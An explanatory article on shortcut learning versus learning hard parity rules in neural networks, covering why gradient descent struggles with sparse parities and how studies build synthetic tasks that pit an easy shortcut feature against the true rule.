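# Shortcut learning versus learning hard rules in neural networks on synthetic parity tasks

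## What are a shortcut, a hard rule and a parity task?

Shortcut learning happens when a neural network (a program that fits a large set of adjustable numbers to examples) learns an easy pattern that works on its training data instead of the rule its designers wanted. To study this, researchers build small artificial tasks that contain both. The hard rule, which determines the correct answer, is usually the parity of certain input bits, meaning whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. The shortcut is an easier feature of the input that gives the same answer most of the time. Because the researchers wrote both rules, they can test which one a trained network uses.

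In an example task, each input is a string of six bits. The correct label is 1 when bits 1 to 3 contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 when they contain an even number. Bit 4 matches the label in 90% of the training examples. Bits 5 and 6 are random and unrelated to the label.

| Bits 1–3 | Bit 4 | Bits 5–6 | Correct label | Output if the network computes the parity | Output if the network copies bit 4 |
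|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 0 | 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |

In the last row, bit 4 is wrong, so the two rules give different answers. A network that always copies bit 4 is still right nine times out of ten on data like this, even though it ignores bits 1 to 3.

The *hard rule* is the function that determines the label on every example, here the parity of bits 1 to 3. The *shortcut* is a different, easier function of the input that matches the label on many training examples, here bit 4. The top two rows are *agreeing* examples, because the shortcut and the hard rule give the same answer, and the bottom row is a *conflicting* example. The *agreement rate*, r, is the share of agreeing examples in the training data, here 0.9. At r = 0.5, bit 4 predicts the label no better than bit 5 does. At r = 1, the training data contains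 no conflicting examples, so the shortcut and the hard rule fit it equally well.

At r = 0.9, the data distinguish the shortcut from the parity rule. One example in ten contradicts the shortcut, and with enough examples only the parity fits them all. A network that learns to copy bit 4 therefore does so despite counterexamples in its training set, which is a large part of why these tasks are interesting.

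The agreement rate r changes only how often each string is drawn. Bit 4 equals the parity in 32 of the 64 six-bit strings and differs from it in the other 32. For r = 0.9, nine out of ten draws come from the agreeing half. Each agreeing string then appears nine times as often as each conflicting one, and the two labels remain equally common. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) sample their data this way in *Complexity Matters*.

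Terms and symbols vary between papers. Qiu and colleagues use the terms "core feature" and "spurious feature", and they call agreeing examples the majority group and conflicting examples the minority group. They write the agreement rate, r in this text, as λ. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) uses λ for the share of conflicting examples, so its λ = 0.1 is r = 0.9. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) calls r the "spurious ratio".

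### Parity in two notations

In 0/1 notation, parity is the sum of the bits modulo 2 (the remainder after division by 2). For the bits 1 1 0, the sum is 2 and the parity is 0. Theoretical papers often use +1 and −1 instead. If 0 becomes +1 and 1 becomes −1, parity becomes the product of the values. The same bits then give (−1)(−1)(+1) = +1, which stands for "even". Each 1 in the string flips the sign, so the product is negative exactly when the number of 1s is odd. Some papers use the opposite mapping, which can put a minus sign in front of the product, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's label −x₁x₂.

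The second notation makes correlations easy to compute. The correlation between two ±1 functions is the average of their product over the data, which is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree half the time and −1 if they never agree. A shortcut with agreement rate r has correlation r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1 with the label, which is 0.8 in the six-bit task.

The parity of two bits is called exclusive-or, or XOR, and equals 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. A *sparse parity* is the parity of k bits hidden among n, where the learner gets all n bits but isn't told which k matter. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) define the (n, k) learning problem as recovering that hidden subset from labelled random strings. Without bit 4's special role, the example above would be a (6, 3) sparse parity, with 20 possible triples. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600.

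### Why part of a parity is worth nothing

Here is the complete three-bit parity:

| Bits | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If you know only that the first bit of a three-bit string is 1, four strings remain, with labels 1, 0, 0 and 1, so you have a 50% chance of guessing the label correctly. If you also learn that the second bit is 0, the remaining strings are 100, with label 1, and 101, with label 0, so your chance is still 50%. The same holds for any other one or two bits.

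Clark and Thornton (1993) give the general argument in *Trading Spaces*. If all but one bit of an n-bit parity are fixed, exactly two strings remain, and they have opposite labels because they differ in one bit. Knowing n − 1 bits therefore leaves the chance of either label at one half, and knowing fewer cannot do better. Under most familiar rules, knowing some of the bits does change the odds. If the label were the majority of three bits, for example, a first bit of 1 would make the label 1 in three cases out of four.

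The six bits in this task form 63 different parities, one for each non-empty subset. At r = 0.9, exactly two of them correlate with the label: the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3 (the hard rule), with correlation 1, and bit 4 alone (the shortcut), with correlation 0.8. All the others have zero correlation, even ones that share two bits with the rule, such as the parity of bits 1, 2 and 5. A learner therefore gets no partial credit for finding two of the three relevant bits. If a network beats 50% accuracy on data where bit 4 is random, its output must depend on all three relevant bits jointly. The lack of partial credit is also why the usual training method has trouble with parity.

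### The networks and their training

That method is gradient descent. A network computes its output from the input and from its adjustable numbers, the weights, which start out random. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels on a batch of examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and each training step moves every weight a little the other way:

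θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss on the batch and η for the step size, or learning rate. When the batches are sampled randomly, the procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the gradient. The formula does not refer to the rule the researcher had in mind, so a drop in the loss counts the same whether it comes from bit 4 or from the parity.

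The simplest network in these studies is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which takes in all the bits at once as a list of numbers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams point out in *Learning Internal Representations* (1986) that a network without hidden units cannot compute even XOR, but could if it had a third input equal to 1 when the first two are both 1 and 0 otherwise. XOR would then be the sum of the first two inputs minus twice the third. Hidden units can learn to supply such extra inputs.

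A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, treats the bits as a sequence of tokens. Its attention layers combine information from different positions, with mixing weights that depend on the tokens, and a small MLP then processes each position. In *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), the transformer receives one token per input coordinate and gives its answer at the last position, which has access to all the earlier ones. The paper's standalone MLP receives the same coordinates as a vector, so both networks have the full input.

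The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, also works on a sequence, but it reads one element at a time and keeps a memory between steps. Learned gates control how much of the old memory survives each step and how much of the new input enters. In principle, an LSTM could compute parity by storing a single bit and flipping it at every relevant 1, but training may not find this solution. *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares LSTMs with transformers on this kind of function.

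Researchers usually test a trained network on fresh examples from the training distribution, the random process that produced the training data. For the six-bit task, this test reveals very little about which rule the network uses. The parity scores 100% and the shortcut scores 90%, but a network that has partly learned another rule could also score 90%. A different test distribution is far more informative. If bit 4 is random at test time, the shortcut's accuracy drops to 50%, and on conflicting examples alone it drops to zero. The parity scores 100% in both cases.

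In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show the same effect with images. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to chance when the layout no longer matched. It had learned to classify by location, whereas a person would have used shape. Location predicted the category perfectly in training, the equivalent of r = 1, so the network could classify the training images correctly without using shape.

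### Why not use photographs or text?

Shortcuts matter because they cause errors on ordinary data. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the X-ray, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

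Such cases show that shortcuts exist, but they are poorly suited to finding out what makes a network take one. Nobody can list all the features in a photograph, and Paren notes that real data sets contain a continuum of them. Geirhos and colleagues describe even the intended rule as "in the eye of the beholder", and for complex problems it is mostly impossible to write down. Partly artificial image sets help to a limited extent. Waterbirds, for example, pairs pictures of birds with land or water backgrounds, so the shortcut is known, but it is unclear how much easier the background is to learn than the bird. Qiu and colleagues object that such sets are built ad hoc, which makes claims about the complexity of the shortcut hard to justify.

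A feature's *predictivity* is how often it matches the label, which is 0.9 for bit 4 and 1 for the parity. Its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Availability is much harder to define than predictivity because it depends on what is "simple" for a network. Paren lists several rival definitions of simplicity, including the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary, the number of parameters a model needs and the length of the shortest description. Peters and colleagues use *sensitivity*, the expected number of input bits whose flip would change the output. The parity of bits 1 to 3 has a sensitivity of 3, because flipping any of the three always changes the answer, and bit 4 has a sensitivity of 1.

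Experimenters can avoid most of this argument by using parities. A longer parity is harder to learn than a shorter one, so they can set each feature's difficulty by its length and, independently, its predictivity by sampling. However, parity is an extreme case because learning part of the rule doesn't improve predictions, whereas learning part of a rule for recognising cows presumably does.

### Where the ideas come from

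Parity was a benchmark for learning algorithms long before anyone paired it with a shortcut. In the 1990s, Chris Thornton wrote a series of reports on why it is hard to learn. In *Parity*, Thornton (1995) calls the problem "statistically neutral" because each value of any single input occurs equally often with either output. Thornton credits this observation to Hinton and Sejnowski (1986). In the report's experiment, networks with 3 to 80 hidden units were trained on 15 of the 16 four-bit strings and tested on the other. They learned the 15 almost perfectly but did much worse than chance on the one left out. In a follow-up, *Backpropagation Can't Do Parity Generalisation*, Thornton (1996) reports that the decision-tree program C4.5 got the left-out string wrong in all 16 versions of the test.

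Performance is worse than chance because removing a string creates a pattern that was not in the full table, and that pattern points to the wrong label for the removed string. For example, when 0000, whose label is 0, is left out, four of the seven remaining strings that start with 0 have label 1. So do two of the three that start with 00, and the only one that starts with 000.

Thornton concluded that backpropagation relies mainly on correlations of this sort. *Parity still isn't a generalisation problem* (1998), a commentary on Clark and Thornton's work, objects that such failures reveal nothing about backpropagation in particular or learning in general. The objection seems right for the four-bit test, because two functions fit the 15 training strings, parity and a function that differs from it only on the missing string, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

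Networks do better on larger parity tasks, which are a fairer test, than Thornton's reports suggest. Weijters, van den Bosch and Postma, in *Learning Statistically Neutral Tasks without Expert Guidance*, trained a network with one hidden layer on 1,000 of the 4,096 twelve-bit strings. They modified backpropagation so that examples with the same label produced similar hidden activity. Nine out of ten runs ended with about 1% error on new strings, and the tenth stayed at chance. Barak and colleagues later succeeded with standard training on sparse parities of up to 30 bits, with up to four of them relevant. Each of their main network designs reached full accuracy in at least a fifth of the trials at a suitable learning rate. Parity is therefore hard for these networks but learnable, as a hard rule must be for a useful comparison with a shortcut.

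Geirhos and colleagues popularized the term "shortcut", which they define as a decision rule that does well on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from a different one. They use it to group related problems that already had other names, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Chou and Hoang cite them for the term six years later. Qiu and colleagues study shortcuts in parity tasks. In one of their tasks, the label is the parity of ten bits, and the shortcut is the parity of four other bits, which matches the label 90% of the time.

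## Why is parity hard for gradient descent, and how do networks learn it?

Very few examples are enough to identify a sparse parity, and a simple algorithm can do it quickly. Gradient descent cannot use that algorithm because it works with averages over many examples, which contain only a weak signal about which bits are relevant. Networks that learn a parity do so by slowly amplifying that signal, usually with no visible improvement for most of training.

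### Few examples are enough

A (50, 3) parity has 19,600 possible triples. A wrong triple gives the correct label for a random string half the time, so each labelled example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong triples. After 20 examples, the expected number of wrong triples left is 19,599/2²⁰, or about 0.02. In general, the number of examples needed to identify the correct subset grows like k log n, so doubling the length of the string adds only about k examples.

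Checking every subset takes too long when k is large, but Gaussian elimination avoids the search. In 0/1 notation, let sᵢ be 1 if bit i is relevant and 0 if it is not. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, in which the s-values at the positions of the 1s add up to the label. If the string 110 has label 0 and the string 010 has label 1, the equations are s₁ + s₂ = 0 and s₂ = 1, so s₁ = 1 and the first two bits are both relevant. With slightly more than n examples, elimination finds the subset in about n³ steps, however large k is.

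Wrong labels ruin this method, because adding two equations also combines their errors. According to Barak and colleagues, researchers believe that any algorithm needs at least n to the power of order k steps to learn sparse parities from even slightly noisy labels. Mikhail Alekhnovich stated this as a conjecture in 2003, and several cryptographic schemes depend on it.

### Why averages reveal so little

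The standard explanation for why gradient methods fail on parity uses the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. In this model, the learner sees only averages over the data, not individual examples. It chooses a function of the input and the label and receives the function's average, which may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. Gradient descent roughly fits this model, since every entry of the gradient is an average over a batch, with some sampling error.

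In ±1 notation, any such function is the sum of two parts. One ignores the label, so its average is the same whichever parity is the right one. The other is the label multiplied by some function q of the input. A query can therefore provide information about the hidden parity only through that parity's correlation with q. Over uniformly random strings, any two different parities have zero correlation with each other, like perpendicular axes, and q cannot point along many axes at once. If q stays between −1 and 1, its correlations with all the parities χ satisfy

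Σ corr(q, χ)² ≤ 1

At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation larger than τ with q, and 0 is an acceptable answer for all the others. If τ = 0.1, an answer of 0 eliminates at most 100 candidates, so in the worst case a learner needs at least 196 queries to find three relevant bits among 50. For six relevant bits, there are 15.9 million candidates and the minimum rises to about 159,000 queries. At a fixed tolerance, the number of queries grows like n^k, which is hardly better than trying every subset of k bits.

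The argument strictly applies only to averages with errors of this kind. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, point out that SGD can learn any parity if the network is contrived so that its updates carry out Gaussian elimination. Ordinary networks do not seem to do anything like this. Barak and colleagues trained a standard MLP on a (50, 3) parity with 49% of the labels flipped at random. Gaussian elimination would have failed on such data, but the MLP still learned the rule.

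### What one gradient step contains

Ordinary networks can nevertheless find the relevant bits because the gradient is slightly different for them. Barak and colleagues demonstrate this with a single hidden unit that outputs max(0, w·x), where w·x is the weighted sum of the bits. All its weights start at 1, and the loss is minus the label times the output. The unit is then active when at least half of the bits are +1, so it takes a majority vote. Averaged over all strings, the gradient for weight i is

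−E[ y · xᵢ · 1(x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ 0) ]

where E stands for the average and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The label y is the product of the k relevant bits. If bit i is relevant, multiplying y by xᵢ cancels that bit, because xᵢ² = 1, and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. If bit i is irrelevant, multiplying by xᵢ adds it, giving a parity of k + 1 bits. The gradient at each relevant weight therefore measures how strongly the majority vote correlates with the shorter parity, and the gradient at every other weight measures its correlation with a longer one. When k is small compared with n, the correlation with the shorter parity is larger. Barak and colleagues call the difference a *Fourier gap*, because a function's correlations with the parities are its Fourier coefficients.

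A case with five bits, two of them relevant, is small enough to work out by hand. One gradient step with learning rate η raises the weights on the two relevant bits by 0.1875η and lowers the other three by 0.0625η. This distinguishes the relevant pair from the other bits, although a single unit of this type cannot compute the pair's parity.

In longer strings the gap is much smaller. For the majority vote, it shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2). An average over N examples has a random error of about 1/√N, so it takes about 1/gap² examples, or n^(k−1), to detect the gap. For n = 50, this gives:

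| Relevant bits (k) | Approximate gap | Examples needed to detect it | Examples needed in principle (log₂ of the number of subsets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 50 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.0028 | 125,000 | 18 |
| 6 | 0.000057 | 312 million | 24 |

These are orders of magnitude, without constants or logarithmic factors. The exact formula for a 51-bit majority vote gives gaps of 0.11, 0.0021 and 0.00013. The table has only even values of k because a plain majority vote has no correlation with parities of even length. For odd k, both kinds of weight therefore get a gradient of zero, and the unit needs a bias (a constant added to its weighted sum) to break the symmetry. By contrast, a one-bit shortcut with r = 0.9 has a correlation of 0.8 with the label however long the string is, so it produces a large gradient from the first step.

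Barak and colleagues extended the single-unit example to a proof that full two-layer networks can learn parity from about n^(k+1) examples. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, reduced this to about n^(k−1). Each example supplies n gradient entries per unit, so their result matches the lower bound of n^k queries, up to logarithmic factors. They used sign SGD, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, and set entries below a threshold to zero. They also helped the network considerably by having its units compute the k-th power of their weighted sum, which builds the number of relevant bits into the design.

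More units can partly replace more examples. Once the relevant bits are known, about k units are enough to represent their parity, whatever the value of n. Finding those bits takes far more units, according to Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*. They derive that, for an idealised learner, the number of examples multiplied by the "effective width" must be about n^(k−1). Effective width counts only units that respond differently from one another. Ordinary training does not seem to exploit this trade-off well. When Barak and colleagues widened their networks, up to three million units in some runs, the number of training steps soon stopped falling.

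### What happens during training

Barak and colleagues found that standard networks needed about n^O(k) steps to learn a sparse parity, at least for small n. They tested 15 network configurations, including MLPs with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units and single units with a sine-wave activation. For each configuration, they tried three loss functions, three ways of initializing the weights, and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. Every batch contained fresh examples (online training). Successful runs took at most 100,000 steps. Transformers also learned the task, but only with batches of at least 16.

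In almost all the configurations, the error stayed near 50% for most of the run and then fell quickly to zero. The exceptions were wide MLPs whose units compute a k-th power; their error fell steadily from the start.

Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the idea that networks find the right subset by random search, even though a long flat stretch followed by sudden success looks like one. A random search would sometimes succeed early by luck, but none of their million runs finished far ahead of the typical time. When they restarted training from the same initial weights with different data, the finishing times were similar, while different initial weights gave different times. Finally, wide networks did not finish much sooner, as they should if they were running many searches in parallel.

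They also found that the largest change in any single weight since the start of training rises steadily while the loss is flat. A weight with a small but consistent gradient moves a distance proportional to the number of steps, so it eventually moves farther than a weight that drifts at random, whose distance is proportional to the square root of the number of steps. In their plots, the largest change clearly differs from the same measure in a network trained on random labels.

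But why does the error fall so suddenly if progress is gradual? Barak and colleagues analyse a simplified network in which this can be calculated. They divide the input into k blocks, each with one relevant bit, and the network multiplies together one weighted sum per block. All weights start at 1, and only the relevant ones have a non-zero average gradient. That gradient is the product of the other relevant weights, so if they all have the same value w, they grow according to

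dw/dt = w^(k−1)

For k = 3, the solution is w = 1/(1 − t), which grows slowly at first and becomes infinite at t = 1. Suppose each block has 100 bits. The 99 irrelevant bits add a random amount of about ±10 to the sum, which the relevant bit has to outweigh. At t = 0.7, w is only 3.3 and the error is still about 49%. By t = 0.97, w is 33 and the error is below 1%. The weights grow smoothly throughout, but the error falls only when the relevant bits begin to dominate all three sums at once.

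This account is well supported for small sparse parities, but the proofs cover fewer cases than the experiments. The theorem for ordinary MLPs assumes starting weights of exactly +1 or −1 and very large batches. In experiments, training also worked with other starting weights and with one example at a time. For larger n, the number of steps grew faster than the power law that fits the small cases.

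### When the network sees the same examples repeatedly

With a fixed training set, a network can also reduce its loss by fitting the individual examples without learning the parity. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) studied a (40, 3) parity with 1,000 training examples, far more than the 14 or so needed in principle to identify the triple. They trained an MLP with 1,000 hidden units and used weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero.

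The network first reached 100% accuracy on the training examples while its accuracy on new ones stayed near chance. Much later, its accuracy on new examples jumped to 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. To see what had changed inside the network, Merrill and colleagues removed hidden units one at a time, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, for as long as the predictions stayed the same. The network needed a large share of its units before the jump, but afterward it needed only six in three of the five runs and eight in the other two.

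These numbers are a clue to how the final network works. Three bits have eight patterns, so eight units can compute the parity if each detects one pattern. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six units. Four units are also enough, but training never produced such a network. The few units that mattered at the end were largely inactive while the network was fitting individual examples. Their weights began to grow rapidly shortly before the jump, and the other units faded.

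Merrill and colleagues describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork and a sparse one, and they think the growth of the sparse one probably causes the jump. The timing is consistent with this, but they did not test it directly, for instance by preventing those weights from growing. The general picture agrees with the online experiments, where a solution can also build up inside a network long before it affects accuracy.

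### What makes a parity easier

A parity becomes much easier when the target also contains simpler terms. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of three ±1 bits:

h₁ = z₁z₂z₃

h₂ = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

The first is a plain parity, and the second is a *staircase function*, in which each term multiplies the previous term by one new bit. Under h₂, the first bit is useful by itself, because the average output is +1 when z₁ is +1 and −1 when z₁ is −1. The gradient therefore picks out bit 1 immediately. Once some units respond to bit 1, the term z₁z₂ gives bit 2 a clear gradient, and bit 3 follows in the same way.

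The general condition is that the terms can be ordered so that each contains at most one bit that has not appeared before. The function z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ meets this condition because its last term contains no new bits. The function z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ does not, because z₃z₄ introduces two new bits at once. Abbe and colleagues proved that, for very wide two-layer networks in a particular training regime, the condition is necessary for learning with a number of examples proportional to n, and nearly sufficient, with some exceptions among symmetric functions. Methods that fit a linear function on top of fixed features find h₁ and h₂ equally hard, needing on the order of n³ examples for each. The staircase's advantage therefore comes from the network's ability to build new features on earlier ones.

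The input distribution can also provide a first step. Parity's lack of partial credit depends on all strings being equally likely, an assumption that *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) drops. In half of its examples all bits are random, and in the other half the k relevant bits are all equal. Because k is odd, the product of equal bits has the same value as each bit. Each relevant bit therefore matches the label in 75% of all examples, while each irrelevant bit matches it in 50%. A single gradient step is enough to separate the relevant bits from the irrelevant ones, and the network then learns the parity with further training. Each relevant bit is as predictive as a shortcut with r = 0.75, but it leads the network to the hard rule because it is part of that rule.

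Other kinds of structure in the input also make parity easier to learn. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026), the label is the parity of three hidden variables, and the network sees many features organised in clusters. Once there were enough features, adding more left the number of examples needed essentially unchanged, whereas with independent random bits it would have kept growing. Real data usually have correlated features, so parity on uniform bits is close to a worst case.

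### Long parities and the starting weights

Statistical queries do not explain why networks also fail on the parity of all n bits. There is only one such function, so a learner could have the answer built in. Shoshani and Shamir study this case in networks with one hidden layer, whose starting weights come from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and they add a little random noise to each gradient step. Such a network can represent a parity of k bits exactly with k + 1 hidden units. They prove that training still makes no progress unless the number of steps, or some other quantity such as the width, is exponentially large in k. For almost all Gaussian weights, the parity's effect on the gradient is exponentially small, so the noise determines where the weights go. With ordinary settings, the theorem's constants limit it to parities with hundreds of relevant bits, so it does not contradict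 the successes with two, three or four.

The starting weights are decisive here. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-layer network can learn the parity of all n bits, or of all but a few, if its weights start at random values of exactly +1 or −1. Each hidden unit's weighted sum then depends only on how many input bits differ from the corresponding weights. Whether that count is odd or even gives the parity of the whole input, up to a sign fixed for each unit. Every hidden unit therefore already contains the answer, and the output layer only has to extract it. One gradient step on the output weights is enough with on the order of n⁴ standard units.

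With Gaussian weights, each bit contributes a different amount to the sum, so the count can no longer be recovered in this simple way. If the rest of the setup stays the same, training does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps. Deviations from ±1 of order 1/n are harmless, but deviations of a large enough constant size remove the needed signal from the hidden layer's gradient. The paper does not establish where between these two sizes the change occurs.

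## How is a task built so that the two rules can be told apart?

A network that can learn a parity in isolation may still fail to learn it when an easier feature predicts most of the labels. The main studies set up this competition in four ways, and the setup determines what each study can show.

### Separate bits for the shortcut and the rule

Qiu and colleagues divide each string into bits for the hard rule, bits for the shortcut and irrelevant bits. They choose one Boolean function for the rule and another for the shortcut. To make a training example, they:

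1. choose "same" with probability r, and "different" otherwise;
2. draw a random string from those on which the two functions give the same answer, or from those on which they give different answers;
3. label the string with the hard rule.

Suppose the shortcut is the parity of bits 1 and 2, the rule is the parity of bits 3 to 6, bits 7 and 8 are irrelevant, and r = 0.9. In the string 10 1110 01, one shortcut bit and three rule bits are 1, so both parities are 1 and the example is agreeing. In 11 1000 10, the shortcut parity is 0 and the rule parity is 1, so the example is conflicting and its label is 1.

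On average, 1,000 training examples contain 900 agreeing and 100 conflicting ones:

| | Shortcut gives 0 | Shortcut gives 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Label 0 | 450 | 50 |
| Label 1 | 50 | 450 |

A real sample would usually contain between about 80 and 120 conflicting examples. The two parities agree on 128 of the 256 possible strings, so each agreeing string appears about seven times on average and each conflicting string about 0.8 times. Nearly half of the conflicting strings never appear.

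Qiu and colleagues prove that a second sampling method gives the same distribution. A share 2(1 − r) of the examples is drawn from all strings with equal probability, and the rest only from agreeing strings. In the example, that means 200 unrestricted draws, about 100 of them conflicting, and 800 draws from agreeing strings. At r = 0.5, every draw is unrestricted, and the task becomes an ordinary sparse parity. This case can serve as a control because the rule and input length stay the same but the shortcut is useless.

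The proof requires at least one of the two functions to be balanced, meaning that it gives both answers equally often, as parities always do. If both functions are balanced, the rule's bits look uniformly random when examined without the shortcut's bits, and vice versa. Neither bit of a two-bit shortcut helps alone, so the network has to learn a small parity even to use the shortcut.

The recipe also works for other functions, such as the thresholded staircase function used by Qiu and colleagues, which outputs +1 if x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂…x_d is at least zero and −1 otherwise. A network can learn this function in parts, which they consider more like learning from real data. However, the function is balanced only when d is odd. Their main staircase task pairs a 7-bit shortcut with a 14-bit rule, and the 14-bit function outputs +1 for about 60% of strings, so a network could beat 50% accuracy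 by always giving the same answer.

### XOR with a one-bit shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar use a very small version of this design, in which the rule is the XOR of bits 1 and 2 and the shortcut is bit 3. The remaining bits, 97 out of 100 in their simulations, are random and irrelevant. The shortcut agrees with the rule in four of the eight possible patterns of the first three bits and conflicts with it in the other four. At r = 0.9, each agreeing pattern has a probability of 22.5% and each conflicting one 2.5%, so a batch of 5,000 examples contains about 500 conflicting ones.

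The small rule makes it possible to analyse training mathematically from start to finish. Four hidden units are enough to compute the XOR, and the networks in the theorem have many more, so if they fail to learn it, the cause cannot be a lack of units.

The main theorem requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink faster than 1/log d as the string length d grows, so the agreement rate r approaches 1. Some strings still contradict the shortcut at any given length. The theorem does not cover a fixed agreement rate such as 0.9. LaBonte and Muthukumar study fixed rates through simulations and a simplified calculation.

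### Sums of integers

In Chou and Hoang's task, each example is a sequence of five integers from 0 to 19, and the label is the parity of their sum. The shortcut is the parity of either the first number or the largest. For the sequence 7, 12, 3, 18, 5, the sum is 45, so the label is "odd". The parity of the first number, 7, matches the label, but the parity of the largest, 18, does not.

Unlike in the previous designs, the shortcut is part of the rule. The first number has the same parity as the sum of all five whenever the other four add up to an even number, which happens in nine out of ten training examples at r = 0.9. Training therefore rewards the network for using the first number, but the network still has to find the other four jointly to learn the full rule.

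The largest number is a slightly less balanced shortcut than the first number. The largest of five random numbers is odd about 56% of the time, because the top value, 19, is odd, while the first number is odd exactly half the time.

Chou and Hoang train on a fixed set of 16,384 sequences, with r = 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. When r = 0.9, about 1,640 of these sequences are conflicting. Each network goes through the training set 15,000 times. Two further sets have 2,048 sequences each, one with only agreeing examples and the other with only conflicting ones.

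They also use a version of the task in which the integers run only from 0 to 10, which they describe as structurally easier. This reduces the number of possible sequences from 3.2 million to about 161,000, so the training set covers roughly 10% of them instead of 0.5%. Better results on this version could come from the simpler inputs, the greater coverage or both.

In another version, the label is the sum's remainder after division by 3, and the shortcut is the same remainder for the first or largest number. With three possible labels, a useless shortcut is right about a third of the time, so a shortcut with r = 0.5 is now informative. Chou and Hoang also test r = 0.15, where the shortcut is right less often than chance, so its answer is evidence against that label. With two labels, a rate below 0.5 would add nothing, because reversing the shortcut's answer turns r = 0.15 into r = 0.85.

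### Several noisy parities side by side

All the tasks so far have a rule that is always right. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) drops this requirement. Its inputs have 32 bits, with an easy feature in the first 16 and an XOR feature in the other 16. The XOR feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the easy feature's predictivity varied from 50% to 100%. Above 90%, the easy feature is the better predictor, so relying on it is not a mistake.

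Paren extends this idea to any number of features. Each feature has its own block of d bits, and its value is the parity of half of them (rounded up), chosen at random. Paren generates an example as follows:

1. Choose the label at random.
2. For each feature, draw a random block whose parity matches the label.
3. With probability 1 − α, flip one relevant bit in the block, so that its parity gives the wrong answer.
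4. Pad the shorter blocks with a neutral value and join all the blocks together.

The number α is the feature's predictivity, and d controls its availability. Suppose an 8-bit block has α = 1 and a 2-bit block has α = 0.6. The 8-bit block then contains the hard rule, and the 2-bit block contains a shortcut that is right in about 60% of examples.

Paren uses this recipe for several comparisons. One compares an 8-bit feature that has a predictivity of 0.85 with a second feature whose length and predictivity vary, so the better predictor depends on the setting. Another combines a perfectly predictive feature of 2 to 14 bits with five weak ones, each with a predictivity of 0.6 and a length of 2, 4 or 6 bits.

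Several weak features can combine into a stronger shortcut. If five independent features are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. To prevent this, Paren also builds a hierarchical data set in which the features' errors are not independent. Whenever a feature is wrong, all the less predictive ones are wrong too. Only the strongest of the five features is right on a tenth of the examples, only the two strongest are right on another tenth, and so on. A network could still do well by using a weaker feature and memorising its exceptions.

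### What each choice lets an experimenter conclude

| Choice | Qiu and colleagues | LaBonte and Muthukumar | Chou and Hoang | Paren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate (r) | From 0.5 to 0.99 | Below 1, but approaching 1 in the theorem | 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 for parity | Depends on each feature's predictivity, from 0.5 to 1 |
| Position of the shortcut | Separate bits | Separate bit | One of the five numbers in the sum | Separate blocks |
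| Training data | Mostly fresh | Fresh | Fixed | Fixed or fresh |
| Noise | None | None | None | Adjustable for each feature |
| Why the shortcut is easier | Lower degree | Degree 1 instead of 2 | One number instead of five | Fewer bits |

The degree of a parity is the number of bits it multiplies in ±1 notation.

At an agreement rate of r = 1, the network in the eight-bit example would be trained only on the 128 agreeing strings, which fit both parities equally well. Which parity it learns therefore depends on the architecture and the training method. Learning the other rule is an error only to the experimenter, who knows which one will hold later. Hermann and Lampinen created this situation with images in which, for example, each shape always came in the same colour.

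If a network keeps using the shortcut when r is below 1, the experimenter can ask why it did not learn from the conflicting examples, or how much longer it would have needed to train to do so. These questions apply only if the training set contains conflicting examples. With r = 0.999 and 1,000 examples, there is a 37% chance that it contains none.

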